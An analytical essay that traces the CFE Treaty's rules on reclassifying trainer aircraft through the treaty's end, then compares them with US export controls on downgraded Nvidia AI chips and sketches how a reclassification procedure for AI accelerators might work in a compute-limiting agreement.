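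Eight Soviet successor states signed an agreement in Tashkent on 15 May 1992 that split the Soviet ceiling of 5,150 combat aircraft among them, with about two-thirds going to Russia and a fifth to Ukraine (FAS, *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty*, 1992). It also split the Soviet right to exempt 100 Mi-24 helicopters. The last column of the table compares one full quota of 550 reclassified trainers with each state's ceiling.

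| State | Combat aircraft | Exempt Mi-24s | 550 trainers as a share of the aircraft ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 3,450 | 50 | 16% |
| Ukraine | 1,090 | 18 | 50% |
| Belarus | 260 | 16 | 212% |
| Armenia | 100 | 4 | 550% |
| Azerbaijan | 100 | 4 | 550% |
| Georgia | 100 | 4 | 550% |
| Moldova | 50 | 4 | 1,100% |
| Kazakhstan (European part) | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Total | 5,150 | 100 | |

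The eight states divided the Soviet stock of bridge-laying vehicles, and in a joint declaration they shared out the 400 land-based naval combat aircraft, 300 to Russia and 100 to Ukraine. But none of the agreement's four protocols divides the trainer caps.

The wording of the original treaty probably explains the omission. The treaty had granted the helicopter exemption to the Soviet Union by name, so its successors had to share it. The reclassification protocol, as published by FAS, gives "each State Party" the right to remove 550 aircraft. Every successor became a party, so on a plain reading each had its own quota of 550, including up to 130 MiG-25Us.

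The treaty's 29 parties had a good opportunity to change this three weeks later, when they met in Oslo on 5 June 1992 to agree how to interpret the treaty's references to the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. FAS's *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* (1992) rewrites the helicopter exemption as a combined total of 100 for the eight successor states but does not mention the trainer caps.

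Separate quotas for the eight states are the better reading, though it rests on what the texts omit. Another party could have objected that eight states cannot inherit more than one state had. The Tashkent agreement applies that principle to the ceilings and the helicopters, where the eight states' combined totals may not exceed the Soviet figures, but it does not extend it to trainers. The Oslo document also declares that it leaves the parties' existing rights unchanged.

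On that reading, the eight states could in theory have reclassified 4,400 trainers, far more than they are likely to have owned. A full quota had equalled about 11 per cent of the Soviet ceiling, but it was half of Ukraine's ceiling and more than double Belarus's. Kazakhstan was allowed no combat aircraft in its European territory but could have based several hundred unarmed trainers there. For most of the states, the only practical limit was now the number of eligible aircraft they had inherited.

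The negotiators set the cap for a single large air force and did not provide for its division. The oversight probably did little harm, because the smaller successors had few aircraft of any kind.

### How many trainers changed status

Governments knew from one another's notices and annual reports how many trainers each state had reclassified. These numbers do not appear in the treaty documents or in the totals usually quoted for the treaty's results.

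Nonproliferation eLearning's *Major instruments of European conventional arms control*, a teaching resource, estimates that the parties eliminated about 52,000 excess items within the area of application, or 69,000 with additional voluntary reductions. These totals cover all five weapon categories and do not separate destroyed aircraft from reclassified ones or list trainers by model.

A firm count would have to come from the states' notifications or from a history based on them. The most likely published sources are the yearbooks for the 1990s from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and the history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, which sent American inspectors to Europe. The agency's history, on the FAS website, describes certification as one of the standard types of inspection. Certification inspections also covered converted helicopters, so this doesn't show how many trainers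 the inspectors saw.

Without a count of reclassified aircraft, the possible range is wide. The lower limit is zero, because states could have met all their obligations by destroying aircraft. The upper limit for the former Soviet fleet is 550 if the successor states shared one quota, or the number of eligible two-seaters they owned if each had its own. The Soviet proposal of July 1990, which would have kept 750 trainers armed, suggests a fleet of many hundreds. Some of those were MiG-29 trainers and other models that the protocol did not cover.

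The breakup of the Soviet Union did not reduce the number of aircraft that had to leave the count. Under the Oslo document, the successor states' reductions had to total at least the difference between the old Soviet holdings and the sum of the states' new ceilings, which was 1,461 combat aircraft on the revised figures of February 1991. Each trainer they reclassified reduced the number they had to scrap by one.

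The Soviet successor states may have used the protocol less than Moscow had expected in 1990. A MiG-23U trainer is useful mainly to an air force that flies MiG-23s. Russia retired its MiG-23s and Su-17s during the 1990s, when money was short, and had little reason to disarm and maintain trainers for aircraft it no longer flew. A state already below its ceiling also gained nothing under the treaty by removing more aircraft from the count.

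The treaty's interim targets gave states a reason to act early. Certifying trainers may have been quicker than cutting up the same number of fighters.

Some states did not finish their reductions on time. According to IFSH, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Russia declared in autumn 1995 that they could not meet all their obligations by the November deadline. Kazakhstan had difficulty with weapons that the Soviet Union had moved east of the Urals before signing the treaty. Russia and Ukraine cited their unfinished division of the Black Sea Fleet, with its marines and coastal units. Russia also admitted that it had dealt with only 2,500 of the 8,000 tanks and armoured vehicles that Soviet forces had withdrawn beyond the Urals.

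None of these explanations involved trainers. A state that missed the deadline for destroying a tank could still destroy it in 1996 and come into compliance, but it could not have reclassified a trainer after the deadline.

### Complaints about compliance

Koulik and Kokoski expected NATO's inspectors to give priority to monitoring aircraft reductions and reclassification. They also passed on a warning that Warsaw Pact air forces routinely painted the same number, in the same colour, on more than one aircraft. An inspector could not be sure of recognising a trainer again by the number on its nose, so the manufacturer's serial number was much more useful.

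The best-known compliance disputes concerned issues other than trainers and reclassification. Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue* describes a US government report to Congress that found Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Armenia and Azerbaijan in violation of the treaty, for reasons ranging from holding too much equipment to denying inspectors full access. According to the report, the violations were not "militarily significant", and Russia and Ukraine were within their overall limits. The United States still declined to certify the same five states as compliant for 2010.

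Disputes over access could have affected trainers indirectly, since an inspector who could not enter a hangar could not check a cockpit inside it. Some disagreements may also never have become public. No one could publish an inspection team's findings without the inspecting state's consent, and Koulik and Kokoski advised governments to discuss minor violations confidentially because they feared that a series of public accusations over them would damage a treaty that was otherwise working.

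Two revisions to the declared totals may reflect confusion over trainers. Between November 1990 and February 1991, Poland lowered its declared number of combat aircraft by 103 (16 per cent) and Bulgaria by 144 (37 per cent). Both countries flew primary trainers, and they may have counted some of these at first and then left them out as exempt. But the revised table in Koulik and Kokoski's study does not include reasons for the changes. Over the same period Romania raised its figure by 98 and the Soviet Union by 166, so the changes may simply have been corrections to hurried declarations.

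### Exempt trainers in combat

Koulik and Kokoski predicted that exempting primary trainers would barely affect the military balance, partly because they thought these aircraft would be difficult to arm. That assumption was already doubtful when they wrote, because Egypt had sent armed L-29s against Israeli ground forces in the October 1973 war, and even the basic L-39 had pylons for bombs and rockets.

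Both types flew in the wars that followed the Soviet collapse. Separatists in Abkhazia used a few L-39s against Georgian forces in 1992 and 1993, and Azerbaijan reportedly used L-29s for ground attack in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Neither type seems to have affected the outcome much. Azerbaijan also had Su-25 attack aircraft and Su-24 bombers, which the treaty counted as combat aircraft and which could carry many times the load of an L-29.

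The largest hostile force of exempt trainers was in Chechnya. When Russian troops left in 1992, they abandoned the aircraft of a Soviet pilot-training centre near Grozny to the separatist government of Dzhokhar Dudayev, a former Soviet bomber general. By most counts there were more than 200, nearly all of them L-29s and L-39s. Measured by number of aircraft, this was a larger air force than several parties to the treaty had, but few of the aircraft were fit to fly and Dudayev had few pilots. Russian jets destroyed almost the entire fleet on the ground on 1 December 1994, at the start of the first Chechen war.

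These episodes are better evidence about the aircraft than about the effect of the exemption. The ceilings did not take effect until November 1995, and before then a state could have used any number of combat aircraft without exceeding a limit. Governments therefore had no reason yet to choose an L-39 over an Su-25 just because the L-39 was exempt. Primary trainers seem to have played a marginal role at most in the later wars in the area, in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine from 2014.

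The L-39 did more damage in Syria, which was not a party to the treaty and lay outside its area of application. From 2012 the Syrian air force used armed L-39s to attack rebel-held towns with bombs and rockets, especially around Aleppo. The rebels had no fighters and few anti-aircraft missiles, so even a slow trainer with a small weapons load could attack repeatedly.

The treaty had the narrower purpose of preventing surprise attack and large-scale offensives between well-armed states, and for that purpose the prediction of 1991 has held up. There is no sign that any party built up a fleet of primary trainers to get around its ceiling. According to the British figures, the trainer fleet shrank almost as fast as the combat fleet over ten years.

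Combat use did not change the legal status of these aircraft either, so an L-39 that had bombed a town still counted as a primary trainer.

### The rules in later agreements

The parties rewrote the treaty in 1999 because its two groups of states no longer matched the actual alliances. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and three of its former members had joined NATO that March. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) replaces the group limits with a ceiling for each country and adds territorial ceilings for ground equipment.

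The agreement kept the trainer rules. Its third article changes six of the definitions in Article II but not the definition of combat aircraft, which contains the sentence exempting primary trainers. The agreement also lists the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification among the documents that form part of the treaty. The window for reclassification had closed four years earlier, so the protocol's main remaining use was to preserve the status of trainers that states had already certified.

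Under the adapted treaty, a state could raise its combat aircraft ceiling by no more than 30 in any five-year period unless all the other parties agreed, and another state had to lower its own ceiling by the same amount. The old quota for reclassified trainers was more than 18 times that limit.

The adapted treaty also dealt with weapons that a government had lost control of, a problem familiar from the wars in the Caucasus. It required each party to account for and control all equipment in the limited categories on its territory. If a party could not do so, any other party could raise the matter. Since primary trainers were not in a limited category, this rule would not have covered a fleet of L-39s like Dudayev's.

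The agreement never came into force. Nonproliferation eLearning lists only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as having ratified it. NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when the agreement was signed. The original treaty therefore remained in effect, including its closed list of Soviet trainers and its ceilings for two groups of states, one of which was no longer an alliance.

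The CFE Treaty also served as a model for arms control in the former Yugoslavia, which had never been a party. In the Florence Agreement of June 1996, the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, Croatia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina with its two constituent entities accepted limits on the same five categories of weapon. Yugoslavia was allowed up to 155 combat aircraft, and Croatia and Bosnia up to 62 each.

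The CFE lists of trainers would have needed changes to suit these countries. Yugoslav pilots had trained on the locally built G-2 Galeb and G-4 Super Galeb, and neither was on the list of exempt primary trainers. Of the seven models eligible for reclassification, only the MiG-21U mattered in the region by the 1990s. The Florence Agreement may have adopted the five CFE categories without adopting every exemption, so citing it as a precedent for the trainer rules requires checking its protocols first.

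### The end of the treaty

Russia notified the other parties in July 2007 that it would suspend the treaty, and suspended it on 12 December. The treaty database of the Netherlands, which keeps the treaty's official records as depositary, reproduces the legal argument that followed. The United States, Türkiye, Canada and the Czech Republic objected that the treaty contained no right of suspension, and Britain and Romania also objected. Russia replied in July 2008 that the right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend.

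Russia stopped sending its annual reports, and ten years later the Ministry of Defence still noted that Russian figures had been unavailable since the suspension. Because checks after certification depended entirely on the owner's continued cooperation, other states could no longer see how many unarmed trainers Russia declared or where it based them, and they could not send inspectors to open the panels.

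The loss was probably small for trainers. All seven eligible models were versions of aircraft that had first flown by 1967, and Russia had already retired most of those aircraft. An air force with MiG-29s and Su-27s would have gained very little by refitting a MiG-21U with its gunsight.

NATO members continued to observe the treaty for some time. In November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped sending Russia their data and notifications and refused its inspections. They said they would still keep to the ceilings and carry out their obligations to the other parties. Britain therefore did not send its trainer figures for the following years to Russia, the country the reporting was mainly meant for.

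On 9 June 2023 Russia gave notice that it would withdraw, effective 7 November. In its note, Russia complained about the enlargement of NATO and the failure to ratify the 1999 agreement, and called Finland's entry into the alliance the last straw. None of its stated reasons concerned trainers.

All 22 parties that belonged to NATO then notified the depositary that they were suspending the treaty, the first on 6 November 2023 and the last on 1 July 2024. Most relied on a rule of international law that allows suspension after a fundamental change of circumstances, and cited Russia's withdrawal and its invasion of Ukraine. The United States, France, Italy and Iceland said they had chosen suspension over withdrawal so that the treaty could resume if conditions changed.

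Four other parties suspended the treaty. Georgia gave notice in November 2023 and Moldova in June 2024. Belarus suspended the treaty towards Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023 and towards everyone else in June 2024. Kazakhstan followed on 2 December 2025. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine are the only parties for which the Dutch record shows neither a suspension nor a withdrawal.

Ukraine was slow to act, given that it had been fighting a full-scale war since 2022. In 2025 its foreign ministry announced that it had begun the process of leaving the treaty, and presented this as part of lifting legal restrictions on the country's defence, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Process to Exit CFE Treaty*. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* reported that on 25 September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky suspended a 1996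 document that set extra limits on ground equipment in the treaty's northern and southern flanks. Three days later he sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty itself.

In *Не минуло й трьох років*, the Ukrainian commentator Yuriy Vyshnevsky (2026) called the delay absurd and wrote that Ukraine had been the last country in Europe still bound by the treaty. That is true only if Armenia and Azerbaijan do not count as European. *ウクライナは防衛能力の制限を受け入れない* (2026), from Ukrinform's Japanese edition, reports that the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in early October that the government was seeking the bill's adoption.

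A state that has suspended the treaty can rearm an unarmed trainer at any time and can build or buy any number of armed two-seaters without counting them. If the treaty resumed, a rearmed trainer would presumably count as a combat aircraft again, and its owner could not reclassify it a second time because the deadline passed in 1995.

A revival looks unlikely for now. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025), who had worked on implementing the treaty as an adviser to the French delegation to the OSCE, asked whether its methods might still inspire a ceasefire in Ukraine. On 5 December 2026, Sputnik Brasil quoted Yulia Zhdanova, head of Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, as saying that talks with the West on conventional weapons were not viable unless they addressed what Russia regards as the root causes of the security crisis in Europe (*Rússia afirma que crise de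 segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas*, 2026).

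## What export controls show about downgraded AI chips

No treaty limits AI chips, but the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Manufacturers, most often the American market leader Nvidia, responded by making slower versions that fell just outside the limits. These downgraded chips resemble the disarmed trainers of the CFE Treaty, because in both cases someone gives up part of a machine's capability to escape a legal limit. However, the treaty's parties agreed in advance which components an owner had to remove, while under the US rules the manufacturer chose what to cut.

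### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and most of the work involves multiplying large tables of numbers together. An accelerator contains thousands of small arithmetic units that do this at the same time. Three properties largely determine how useful it is:

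- **Arithmetic speed** is the number of multiplications and additions the chip can do each second. It matters most in training, when the model processes vast amounts of text and adjusts its weights.
- **Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units. A model that is writing an answer produces one word or part of a word at a time, and has to read its weights again for each one. The arithmetic units often sit waiting for data.
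- **Links between chips** matter because a large model does not fit on one chip. Training can take thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia connects the chips inside a server with fast links called NVLink and uses a slower network between servers.

A manufacturer can reduce any of these properties without changing the others, so the effect of a downgrade depends on which property the law measures.

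### How the US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, measures arithmetic speed by "total processing performance", or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) prints the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

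MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count this as two operations on their data sheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Most chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies speed by bit length to make speeds at different lengths comparable. If a chip gets different results at different lengths, the highest one counts.

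A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most tightly controlled class. A chip reaches that figure at 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, can do about 661 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It has 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384 and the same maximum advertised clock speed. Its 588 trillion operations per second give a TPP of about 4,707, or 2 per cent below the threshold. (Nvidia advertises figures twice as high for both cards, but these assume a shortcut that skips zeros, which the formula ignores.)

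The formula uses the manufacturer's highest claimed speed, so an owner could run a 4090D slightly faster than advertised and exceed 4,800 without changing the chip's legal status.

The rules also measure "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could get around the limit on powerful chips by buying more small ones. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is in the top class if its density is 5.92 or more. A middle class covers chips with somewhat lower combinations of TPP and density.

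The table compares the main chips using Nvidia's specifications, from which the TPP and density figures are calculated. The first six chips listed are the versions made for large servers.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 900 |
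| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 900 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1.0 | None |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 1.0 | None |

### The A800, H800 and H20

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP formula and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia could have escaped the rule by reducing either property. It chose to reduce the link speed. The A800, announced a month after the rule, was an A100 with its NVLink speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, which followed in 2023, had less than half the link speed of the H100 but did the arithmetic that matters for AI just as fast.

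A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some chips outside the limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link speed test and added one for performance density. The limits then covered the A800 and H800, because they depended only on arithmetic performance.

Nvidia then cut arithmetic speed instead of link speed. The H20, which it began selling in China in 2024, had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but the same link speed and 19 per cent more memory bandwidth. The middle class of controlled chips begins at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 fell below both thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. Its density was low partly because Nvidia used a chip as large as the H100 and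 limited its performance. The formula counts area whether or not the circuits on it run at full speed.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's disclosure to investors, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 thresholds had not covered either property. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

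Each limit therefore lasted one to two years before officials decided that the chips designed around it were too capable. The closed list of trainers avoided this problem, but it covered only old designs that nobody was going to improve, while Nvidia was releasing a new generation of chips about every two years.

### The return to full-strength chips

The H20 ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August it agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, partly on the grounds that it might contain hidden controls.

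On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The H200 is the same model that American companies buy, not a downgraded version, and has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

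The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials would now review applications to export a chip to China case by case if it had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's specifications, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the TPP limit to include a chip already on sale.

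Two of the conditions resemble parts of the trainer protocol. The total TPP of a model exported to China could not exceed half of what the manufacturer had shipped to American customers, which limits the damage from a mistaken approval much as the cap of 550 did. An independent laboratory also had to test each shipment before it left the United States. It could test a representative sample from a batch, and had to confirm that the chips' arithmetic speed, memory and links were no better than the exporter had stated.

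These tests are narrower than a CFE certification. They measure how fast a chip runs on the day of the test, and the rule does not require a check on whether a buyer could make it faster afterwards. That omission matters little for an H200, which has no disabled performance to restore, but it would matter for a chip deliberately slowed down.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says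 no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

By then officials were also restricting Chinese companies' access to chips outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 758 H200s. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips between buildings.

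A limit on the combined total is harder to design around than a limit on each chip, because making every chip slower only lets a customer use more of them. But the new rule applies only to chips in the controlled classes, so it would not cover a data centre full of chips just below those thresholds.

### Chips for games and chips for data centres

The rules exempt a chip "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this exemption in 2023 so that the new limits would not cover more and more ordinary products as they improved.

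The RTX 4090D depends on this exemption, because its density of 7.7 would put it in the top class if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Nvidia also made a data-centre card for China, the L20, from the same underlying chip design, but had to reduce its performance much further. By its reported specifications, the L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. The gaming card can legally be about two and a half times as fast at AI arithmetic as the L20 because Nvidia designed and sold the two cards for different uses.

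Like the CFE Treaty's working definition of a primary trainer, this test does not depend on what the owner later does with the machine. A gaming card still counts as one after a Chinese company installs it in a server. Workshops in China rebuild 4090s and 4090Ds on a commercial scale, doubling the memory and adding a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit in one server.

One advantage of the chip rule over the treaty's definition is its numerical ceiling, which the treaty never set for primary trainers. The RTX 4090 exceeds the ceiling, so exporters need a licence to send it to China unless they notify officials and the officials raise no objection within 25 days.

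The other advantage is that "marketed" is easier to prove than "designed". The Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters who give such notice for a data sheet or other document showing whether the chip is meant for data centres or consumers. Nvidia's gaming software licence has also prohibited most data-centre use since 2017. But this evidence comes from the seller, who profits from the exemption, and a software licence does not stop a buyer in another country.

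Earlier in production, the burden of proof is closer to the CFE type rule. A factory that makes or packages an advanced chip must presume that the chip belongs in the top class and is meant for data centres. The factory can overcome this presumption with a data sheet from an approved designer or, in some cases, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers in certain countries, according to Morrison Foerster.

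Nvidia's next gaming card for China resembled a disarmed trainer even more closely. The RTX 5090D of January 2025 kept all the processing cores of the standard RTX 5090 and ran games about equally well. Nvidia restricted only its AI arithmetic, lowering its TPP from about 6,700 to 4,750. But the 5090D can still do about 70 per cent of the standard card's AI work, whereas a disarmed trainer cannot use weapons at all.

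### What developers did with the downgraded chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the most detailed account of training on these chips. According to its technical report of December 2024, it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the full cluster. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. V3 performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests.

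The slow links made the work harder. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one piece of text, and the engineers also limited how far data had to travel by sending each piece to no more than four servers. Nvidia had slowed only the links inside each server, so DeepSeek could still buy a fast network to connect the servers.

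DeepSeek then used H800s to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that this stage took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000. The company also used H800s to run both models for the public. Over one day in February 2025, it used an average of about 1,800 chips to generate 168 billion tokens, which are words and parts of words.

The evidence on the H20 is thinner and mostly concerns running models. In 2025, engineers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a system that used H20s for the work that depends most on memory and a different Nvidia chip for the heavy arithmetic. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported that year that it had trained a model of about 300 billion weights on lower-performance chips and cut its computing costs by about 20 per cent. Its paper identifies the chips only by letter. One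 matches the H20's speed and memory, but it is unclear how much of the training used it.

### Whether the downgrades preserved a useful gap

The link-speed downgrade of 2022 achieved little. DeepSeek had to use some engineering effort and part of each chip's capacity to work around it, but the chips' arithmetic performance was not reduced, and the company trained a highly capable model. Its cluster had a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the amount that now requires a licence for remote access. The US government had reached much the same conclusion about such chips over a year before V3 appeared.

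The case for the H20 is better. If arithmetic speed were the only constraint, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to train V3 in the same 57 days, or more than a year on 2,048 of them. Matching one H100 takes almost seven H20s and nearly four times the electricity. A well-funded company can pay for this, but it can train fewer models and run fewer experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In its paper on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading American models because it was trained with less computing power.

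These statements show that a shortage of computing power hurt Chinese developers, but not how much of the shortage came from downgrading, because the export rules also reduced the number of chips companies could buy. DeepSeek also had access to chips that were not downgraded. Its parent company had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began, and DeepSeek used A100s for early experiments on R1.

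The H20's disadvantage was much smaller in running models. It can generate text faster than an H100 when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. This became more important after the H20 was designed, because reasoning models such as R1 write thousands of words before they answer. These models also learn by generating many attempts at a problem and being rewarded for the good ones, so chips that run models well have also become more useful for training them.

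A limit on chips' arithmetic speed can slow the training of large models, but only if the rules also limit the number of chips, because ten thousand slow chips still make a supercomputer. Limiting speed does much less to restrict how many copies of a finished model a country can run. The CFE negotiators had an easier task, because disarmed aircraft add nothing to an attack, however many an air force owns.

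## How a reclassification procedure for AI accelerators could work

No international agreement limits AI computing power, and the politics are unpromising. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of the most advanced models. The executive who proposed it conceded that the United States and China might not be able to achieve a verifiable limit. Researchers have still drafted agreements to limit computing power, and the drafts suggest roughly where a procedure for exempting downgraded accelerators would fit.

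### What the proposals cover

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

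The draft enforces these limits through controls on AI chips, which it measures in "H100-equivalents". One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100. Any group of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory (the total for 16 H100s), must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach the banned number of operations.

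Owners may keep smaller groups of chips elsewhere if they do not pool them, network them or move them around to avoid monitoring. A new technical body could also approve larger training runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Owners would qualify for these exemptions by having few chips or an approved purpose, not by modifying the chips.

Two other reports deal with verification more than with the limits themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, considers only the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, so that checks do not intrude on smaller users. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford, cautiously assumes that developers will be able to split training between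 distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, small data centres would need rules too, and developers could use an exemption for small users to get around the agreement.

Scher and colleagues discuss historical precedents for each article of their draft. For the chip rules they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, several nuclear treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not the CFE Treaty. No published proposal seems to use the trainer protocol as a model. Any chip version of the protocol, and the parallels between disarming a trainer and slowing a chip, are therefore extrapolations from the 1990 text.

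The MIRI draft provides for slowing chips only as a condition of using them inside monitored facilities, not as a way to exempt them. If an owner cut 17 H100s to a fifth of their speed, they would have the computing power of only 3.4 H100s, but their 1,360 gigabytes of memory would still put them over the limit. The draft counts even broken chips as working until the technical body has arranged for someone to certify their destruction.

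A reclassification procedure would be more useful in an agreement that capped each state's total computing power. A state over its cap could slow some of its chips instead of scrapping them, much as the Soviet Union could keep flying its disarmed trainers. The slowed chips could still run finished models for hospitals, universities and businesses.

### Which chips, and how many

The trainer protocol had a closed list of seven models. A list of chips would have to name the underlying design as well as the product, because manufacturers sell the same design under several names. A version of the type rule could then apply, so that every product based on a listed design counted in full unless its owner had reclassified it.

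A list of exempt chips fixed at signature would soon leave out most of the chips in use, which could be an advantage. If only designs already out of production were eligible, no factory could add to the exempt stock. That stock would shrink as chips wore out, like the stock of unarmed trainers but probably faster, since Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years. An open list would encourage manufacturers to design new chips that qualify for the exemption, as Nvidia designed chips to comply with US export rules.

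The cap of 550 trainers equalled about 11 per cent of the Soviet aircraft ceiling. The same share of a ceiling of one million H100-equivalents would be about 110,000 chips that originally ran as fast as an H100. The cap should count chips at their original speed because an owner who cheated would regain it. It should also be a percentage of each state's ceiling rather than a flat figure like 550, which stopped making sense when the Soviet Union broke up.

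### What to disable, and how

Chips have no equivalent of a trainer aircraft's weapon system to remove, because the same arithmetic units train and run AI models. A chip protocol would instead have to limit arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and the speed of links to other chips. It would need all three limits, since Nvidia responded to each US rule by cutting the property it limited. The MIRI draft lets its technical body restrict the same three properties, along with the precision of the numbers a chip can process.

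An owner or manufacturer could impose such limits by removing memory or the hardware that links chips together. They could also set fuses, which are tiny elements inside a chip that an electric current can permanently change. Manufacturers already use fuses to switch off faulty sections of a chip and sell it as a slower model. The owner or manufacturer could also limit the chip through its firmware, the basic software that controls it.

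| Method | How reversible | How inspectors could check it | Can it be applied to chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical removal of memory or links | Reversible with spare parts and a skilled workshop | By eye or with X-rays | Links fairly easily; memory with difficulty on the largest chips, where it is bonded beside the processor |
| Permanent fuses | Very hard to reverse, if no other setting can override them | A speed test, an electronic reading of the fuses, and microscope examination of a few sacrificed chips | Only if the manufacturer left unused fuses and a way to set them |
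| Firmware limit | Easy to reverse for anyone who has unrestricted firmware that the chip will accept | A speed test and a check of the installed firmware, both valid only at that moment | Yes, through an update |

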